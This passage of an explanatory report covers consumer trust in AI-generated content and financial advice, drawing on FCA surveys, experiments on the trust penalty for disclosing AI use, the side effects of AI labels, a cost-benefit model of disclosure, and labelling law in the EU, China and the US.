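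Labelling the advice as AI-generated made no detectable difference to trust. AI-generated stories do face a penalty, which suggests that readers care less about who wrote financial advice than about who wrote a story. The style of the advice mattered more. When participants compared three versions of the same recommendation, 47% preferred the one written like a financial planner and 24% the one written like a neutral AI assistant. Only 7% said the named source had affected their ranking. But three quarters of the participants used AI regularly or frequently, so a more typical group might have minded the label more.

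Willingness falls more clearly when AI takes over the decision. The FCA described financial services to people at three levels of independence:

| What the AI does | All five services | Managing insurance | Saving and investing | Moving money between one's own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and the customer acts | 36% | 46% | 34% | 24% |
| Acts, with permission each time | 30% | 39% | 28% | 21% |
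| Acts alone, within limits the customer has set | 20% | 24% | 20% | 16% |

Acceptance fell six points when the AI was allowed to act, and another ten when the customer's approval was no longer required. Everyone saw the levels in this order, which may have encouraged them to give a lower answer each time. The pattern still makes sense, because a bad switch of insurance costs the customer the same whether or not she approved it, but being asked for approval gives her a chance to stop it.

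The stakes don't easily explain the last column. People were more willing to have AI help with investing than with moving money between their own accounts, even though a bad investment is harder to reverse than a transfer. Just 24% would use AI even at the first level, where it only watches the accounts and gives warnings. People may dislike being watched, or feel that they can manage their accounts without help.

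The results suggest that when the stakes are higher, people still ask AI for advice, but they check it more and delegate less. A company planning a pension assistant should therefore worry less about whether customers will talk to it than about when it acts on their behalf.

### Why people use advice they don't fully trust

People increasingly use tools like ChatGPT for financial information or advice, but only 26% of people in the FCA's survey considered them a reliable source. STRAT7 found that 53% trusted ChatGPT for this, compared with 92% who trusted banks' websites.

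Separating users from non-users explains part of the puzzle. Among people who had used AI for their finances, 57% considered it reliable. They made up about 18% of the sample, which implies a figure of about 19% for everyone else. Most of the distrust therefore comes from people who don't use it, but the 43% of users who didn't consider it reliable must have some other reason.

Cost is a plausible reason why consumers accept financial advice from a chatbot. Suppose a woman wants to know which of two savings accounts is better for her, and the right choice is worth £40 a year. She is unlikely to pay an adviser £200 to answer that. Without the chatbot, she would probably guess or spend an evening reading, and the chatbot doesn't have to be very reliable to be a better option, particularly if she can check the interest rates herself.

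Privacy may help too. Sandle (2026), in *AI becomes the first stop for financial questions*, describes people taking questions about debt or pensions to AI because they would be embarrassed to ask a person. In the FCA's survey, 31% of AI users saw not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person as a benefit. But privacy concerns also keep people away. When the FCA asked about barriers, the most common answer, given by 59%, was distrust of what AI would do with their data. People who ask AI avoid telling another person about their finances but share the information with a company, so their choice presumably depends on whether they fear embarrassment or a data leak more.

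Evidence is mixed on whether people turn to AI because they have no access to a human adviser. Financially vulnerable people were more willing than average to use an AI that makes recommendations (46% compared with 36%). But people with household incomes below £15,000 were less willing (25%), whereas we would expect them to be the most willing if people used AI mainly because they could not afford an adviser. STRAT7 also found that AI users had an average household income of £69,475, about twice that of non-users.

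Age may explain some of this, since many older people have retired on lower incomes and seldom use AI for anything. The income figures are also consistent with the savings account example, because a well-paid lawyer also has small questions that aren't worth hiring an adviser for either.

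## Whether and how to disclose AI use

An AI label made no detectable difference to trust in financial advice, but labelling has a downside in most other settings. People still want labels. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans feel strongly about being able to tell whether a person or AI made a picture, video or text. Search Engine Journal's *Pew* reports that 76% called this extremely or very important, but only 12% felt confident that they could tell. In Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults, 71% favoured requiring clear labels and 6% opposed it. Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) reports that 86% of people in Meltwater's international survey wanted disclosure.

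*Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of AI in news writing, uses the term "transparency dilemma" for the problem that disclosing AI use can reduce readers' trust. This is mainly a dilemma for publishers, since readers can consistently want disclosure and trust the content less because of it. Someone buying a used car wants to know whether it has been in a crash, and offers less if it has, though she may respect the seller for telling her. Many people probably want AI labels for the same reason, so that they can discount or avoid labeled content.

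Some people want to know whether AI was used but don't plan to act on that information. Pew Research Center asked people how they would react in seven scenarios, such as learning that AI had made a painting they liked. Answers to all seven were more negative than positive, but many people said their view wouldn't change.

### Losing trust by admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted companies 18% less when the companies' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and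 used it often. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it, didn't prevent the drop.

These experiments measured trust in whoever used the AI, whereas most experiments with labels measure opinions of the content, and the two can differ. Readers in Rae's study didn't find texts significantly less trustworthy when AI was the stated author, but they did think the creator was less qualified. This matters to a designer, for example, because clients who like a logo may still take their next job elsewhere if they think the designer is less qualified.

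Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, attribute the fall in trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's behaviour is proper for the setting. They argue that people first notice that using AI is unusual, which makes them doubt the person's sincerity and commitment to the work. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance who shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six had concerns, for example that she was "taking the easy route", but 54 had none, so any norm against this is far from universal.

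In another experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Those who saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter trusted the director less (an average of 2.38, compared with 2.81). A dismissal letter is close to a worst case because people expect the sender to put effort into it, as they do with a wedding speech. The loss of trust might be much smaller for an AI-drafted delivery notice.

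Schilke and Reimann caution that they can't be sure of the order of events, because they measured people's perceptions without changing them one at a time. The order matters for predicting whether the penalty will last. If it starts with AI use being unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes routine, but if people mainly resent the missing effort, it could persist however common AI becomes. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is still unclear whether the penalty will fade.

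Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Someone who cares only about being trusted therefore does best by staying silent, unless the AI use is discovered, in which case silence is the worst choice.

### Suspicion without a label

People can also suspect AI where there isn't any. The Nielsen Norman Group, which studies how people use websites, published a test of this in August 2026. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI, describes how 77 US adults looked at six versions of a fictional consulting firm's homepage for ten seconds each. The versions differed only in the main picture, which was generated by ChatGPT in three and a stock photograph in the other three. Nobody told the participants which was which.

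The two kinds of picture received statistically indistinguishable ratings for trust and professionalism. But participants who guessed that a picture was AI-generated rated the whole site worse, whether or not they were right. One participant called a photograph of real people "fake/AI generated".

The finding about suspicion is the weaker of the two. The researchers didn't report how many people suspected AI or test whether the difference could be due to chance. As with the *Super Mario Bros.* levels, dislike may also have caused the suspicion, not the reverse. The finding that AI pictures did no harm is stronger, although 77 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

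The same article describes an experiment by Yang, Liu, He and Chu that tested whether labeling real photographs as such helps a firm. The 276 participants saw a product page for a power bank or a perfume, with the picture labeled "AI-generated", "human-generated" or not at all. The "human-generated" label had no significant effect. The "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by about half a point for the power bank, but not significantly for the two products together. Perhaps people use a picture of a power bank to count the sockets and expect a picture of perfume to be a fantasy anyway, but the result is close to the borderline of significance and needs repeating.

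Pipeline Mag also reports that people were more likely to buy after seeing the AI mark. This claim is based on a figure that excludes the mark's effects through authenticity and two other perceptions, so it doesn't show that the mark increased purchase intentions overall.

### How labels affect everything around them

Labeling one image can change how people judge another. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs and six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the AI images. The labels said "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated how likely it was that the event shown had really happened.

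On a scale of 0 to 100, either label lowered the rating of the image it was on by about 9 points (0.27 or 0.28 standard deviations). Seeing labels also raised the ratings of unlabelled images by about 2 points (2.4 for real photographs and 1.1 for AI images). Only the rise for real photographs was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises differed. If unlabelled AI images do gain, labels help people who conceal their use of AI as well as honest photographers.

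The two-point increase can add up because most posts in a feed have no label. If five of 100 images had labels, belief would fall by a total of 45 points across the labeled images (5 × 9) and rise by 190 across the rest (95 × 2). These estimates may be too high, because they assume that labeling five images in 100 has as much influence as labeling three in 12, the share that participants saw.

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) found that people who saw labels on AI images were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. The 1,354 participants, from the US and the EU, judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. When a false claim came with an AI image, labels raised the share of correct judgments from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated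 with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. About three quarters of the people who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

An "AI-generated" label describes how content was made, but people partly treat it as a sign that the content is inaccurate. A furniture shop that labels an accurate AI-generated picture of a sofa may therefore make customers doubt that the sofa looks as shown, and may make a rival that uses a misleading photograph seem more honest. The shop can reduce this problem by saying which parts of the picture customers can rely on, for example "real sofa, AI-generated room".

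### When disclosure pays

A maker who cares only about income would decide whether to disclose AI use by comparing what the content is expected to be worth with and without a label. Suppose it is worth v to its maker if nobody knows that AI was involved. A label multiplies this by f, so f is 0.8 if the audience values labelled content at 80% of its unlabelled value. If the maker conceals the AI use, there is a probability p that somebody finds out, in which case the content is worth k × f × v, where k is a number below 1 that reflects the further loss in value from having hidden it.

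Disclosing is worth fv, and concealing is worth (1 − p)v + pkfv on average. Disclosure is therefore better when

f > (1 − p) / (1 − pk)

If being caught leaves the content worth half its labelled value (k = 0.5), the threshold is about 0.95 when the chance of discovery is 10%, 0.67 when it is 50%, and 0.18 when it is 90%. Disclosure is therefore the better choice at a 10% chance only if the label lowers the content's value by less than about 5%, but at a 90% chance it is better even if the label lowers the value by 80%.

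If k is 1, being caught does no more harm than disclosing, so the threshold is 1 and disclosing never leaves someone better off. Self-interest therefore favors disclosure only if people punish concealment. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that people do, but not that this punishment halves the value of the work.

By the same formula, disclosure is the better choice when the chance of discovery is above (1 − f) / (1 − kf). The table gives this threshold for measured penalties, again with k at 0.5.

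| What carried the AI label | What fell | Fall | Disclosure pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | Clicks | 31.5% | 48% |
| A graphic designer's work | Clients' trust | 20% | 33% |
| A company's advertisements | Investors' trust | 18% | 31% |
| A professor's grading | Students' trust | 16% | 28% |
| Pictures of people in underwear or swimwear | Reported arousal | 8% | 15% |
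| A short story | Price offered for the ending | 1% (not significant) | 2% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it assumes that income falls as much as trust does, which is unlikely, and the value of k is a guess. If being caught costs only another 10% (k = 0.9), the threshold for advertisements rises from 48% to 82%. The figure for the story is also uncertain, because Abel and Johnson couldn't rule out a fall of a sixth, which would raise its threshold to 29%. Still, a novelist and an advertiser who face the same chance of being caught could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

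The chance that someone discovers undisclosed AI use depends heavily on the size of the audience. Most people are poor at spotting AI, but one person who spots it can tell everyone else. Suppose each viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing the AI and making it public. A picture with 100 viewers has about a 1% chance of exposure, and one with 20,000 viewers has about an 86% chance. A national brand therefore has a much stronger selfish reason to disclose than a small shop.

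The calculation simplifies the model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), which gives the same threshold when a platform does not penalize concealment. The full model adds such a penalty, the platform's commission, the money that AI saves and the option for creators not to use AI. In the model, a platform's detector catches concealed AI use and is right more than half the time, so a 10% chance of being caught falls outside the model. Wu and colleagues also assume that creators whose human work is wrongly flagged can clear their names at no cost, an assumption that favors detectors.

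In a model by Wu and colleagues, creators whose audiences object most to AI avoid using it as long as human work is still competitive. Creators whose audiences object somewhat less use AI and hide it, and those whose audiences hardly mind disclose it, so labels appear mostly on content for the people who care least about them. If AI becomes so good that nobody makes content without it, creators with the most hostile audiences also conceal their use. This is an argument against leaving disclosure to creators' self-interest, although in the model a duty to disclose leaves creators as a group worse off.

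The sum also leaves out the harm to the customer. A landlord who hides the fact that a sea view is AI-generated might have only a 5% chance of being caught before the booking and make a good profit, but the renter has still paid for a view that isn't there. His duty not to deceive her doesn't depend on how likely he is to be caught. Requiring disclosure for every use of AI would be excessive, since nobody is wronged when a shop uses a chatbot to correct the spelling on its website. A reasonable test is whether, without disclosure, the customer would believe something false that affects her decision. If she would, the maker should disclose the use of AI even when hiding it would be more profitable. In a survey cited by Low (2026), 63% of consumers thought that brands have a duty to disclose AI in their marketing.

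### What a label should say

A carpenter films herself at work and has an AI voice read her script. She could mark the video "AI-generated", say only that the voice is AI-generated, or say that and add "Filmed and written by" with her name.

A mark that shows only that AI was used is the quickest to read and the most likely to mislead. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe earlier research in which people found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less credible even when they were true, partly because they assumed that AI had done everything. Viewers might similarly conclude that the carpenter doesn't exist. One maker of finance posts told LeeYouk that they hadn't disclosed using AI to extend pictures to fit a layout because they feared viewers would think the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly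 flagged their pictures. The new wording offends fewer people, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues question how much people can still learn from it.

Stating which parts are AI-made corrects the false impression. LeeYouk describes a system in which creators mark the AI-made areas of a picture and explain how and why they made them. Fifteen creators said it helped them describe their work precisely, and 15 viewers said it made them more aware of partial edits. But viewers who approved of a disclosure didn't always trust what the picture showed. That seems right, because an honest account of how somebody made a picture of a battle doesn't prove that the battle happened.

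Evidence conflicts on whether more detailed disclosures put people off. Longer labels didn't make the students in Jingruo Chen and colleagues' experiment less willing to like or share images. LeeYouk, however, cites research on news in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants preferred the detail. The second result is more relevant to a publisher because subscribing, unlike pressing "like", costs money. Those disclosures also covered human oversight and accountability, and a long notice about safeguards may make readers wonder what went wrong.

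The evidence that it helps to credit human contributors is mostly indirect. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reacted less harshly to a brand when it presented AI as an assistant rather than a replacement. In YouGov's poll, almost twice as many people found an AI-generated film acceptable if a human wrote the script. But readers in experiments described by PsyPost judged work by a person and AI together as harshly as work by AI alone, and in Schilke and Reimann's research, telling people that a human had reviewed the output didn't remove the penalty for disclosing AI use.

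These results may differ because the person's contribution differed. "Reviewed by a human" describes a job that few customers care about and that may have taken only seconds. Audiences do come for a script, or for a table that somebody built on camera. Credit should help most when it names the person who did the part people value. Schilke and Reimann also suggest showing effort and human ownership, but haven't tested whether this works.

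The carpenter's best choice is probably the third label, since it includes everything in the second and gives viewers a reason to watch. A platform could check this by showing each viewer one of the three labels at random and counting how many finish the video and follow her. Platforms also have a reason to keep labels simple. Most of the 18 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups wanted a label on every AI-generated image, because they found exceptions too hard to decide on. Some proposed a separate label for edited images, which could be a compromise, with the details one click away.

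### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act sets the main rules. They began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law divides the work between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them:

- Providers must tell people when they are interacting with AI, and must put marks in AI-generated content that software can read.
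- Deployers must tell people when they see a deepfake or certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They must also say when they use AI to recognize people's emotions or sort them into categories by their physical features.

A machine-readable mark alone therefore doesn't satisfy a deployer's duty to disclose AI use to its audience. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the notice must be clear and accessible, and that people must receive it no later than when they first see the content or use the system. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a voluntary code of practice came out on 10 June 2026. Companies that don't sign it may face closer scrutiny. Breaking the labelling rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

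The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. It covers AI-generated or manipulated images, sound and video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing AI-generated picture of a sofa that a shop sells seems to fit, even though no person appears in it, while a cartoon cat doesn't. An invented fashion model is harder to classify because she resembles nobody in particular, but the real coat she wears may bring the picture within the definition. The Act has lighter disclosure rules for work that is evidently artistic, fictional or satirical, and exempts some standard edits from machine-readable marking.

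China's rules are broader. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have needed both a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's data, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. China also penalizes people who remove labels or who label human-made work as AI-generated, so a company can't avoid penalties by labelling everything it publishes.

The US has no equivalent national law. President Biden's 2023 order promoted standards for marking AI content, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. Some states have their own rules. Low reports that in 2025 New York became the first state to pass a law requiring businesses to disclose AI-generated people in their marketing. The law covers invented fashion models, which the EU's definition may not. Besides its law on altered property pictures, California has an AI Transparency Act that regulates AI tools. It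 requires the companies it covers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer users a visible label.
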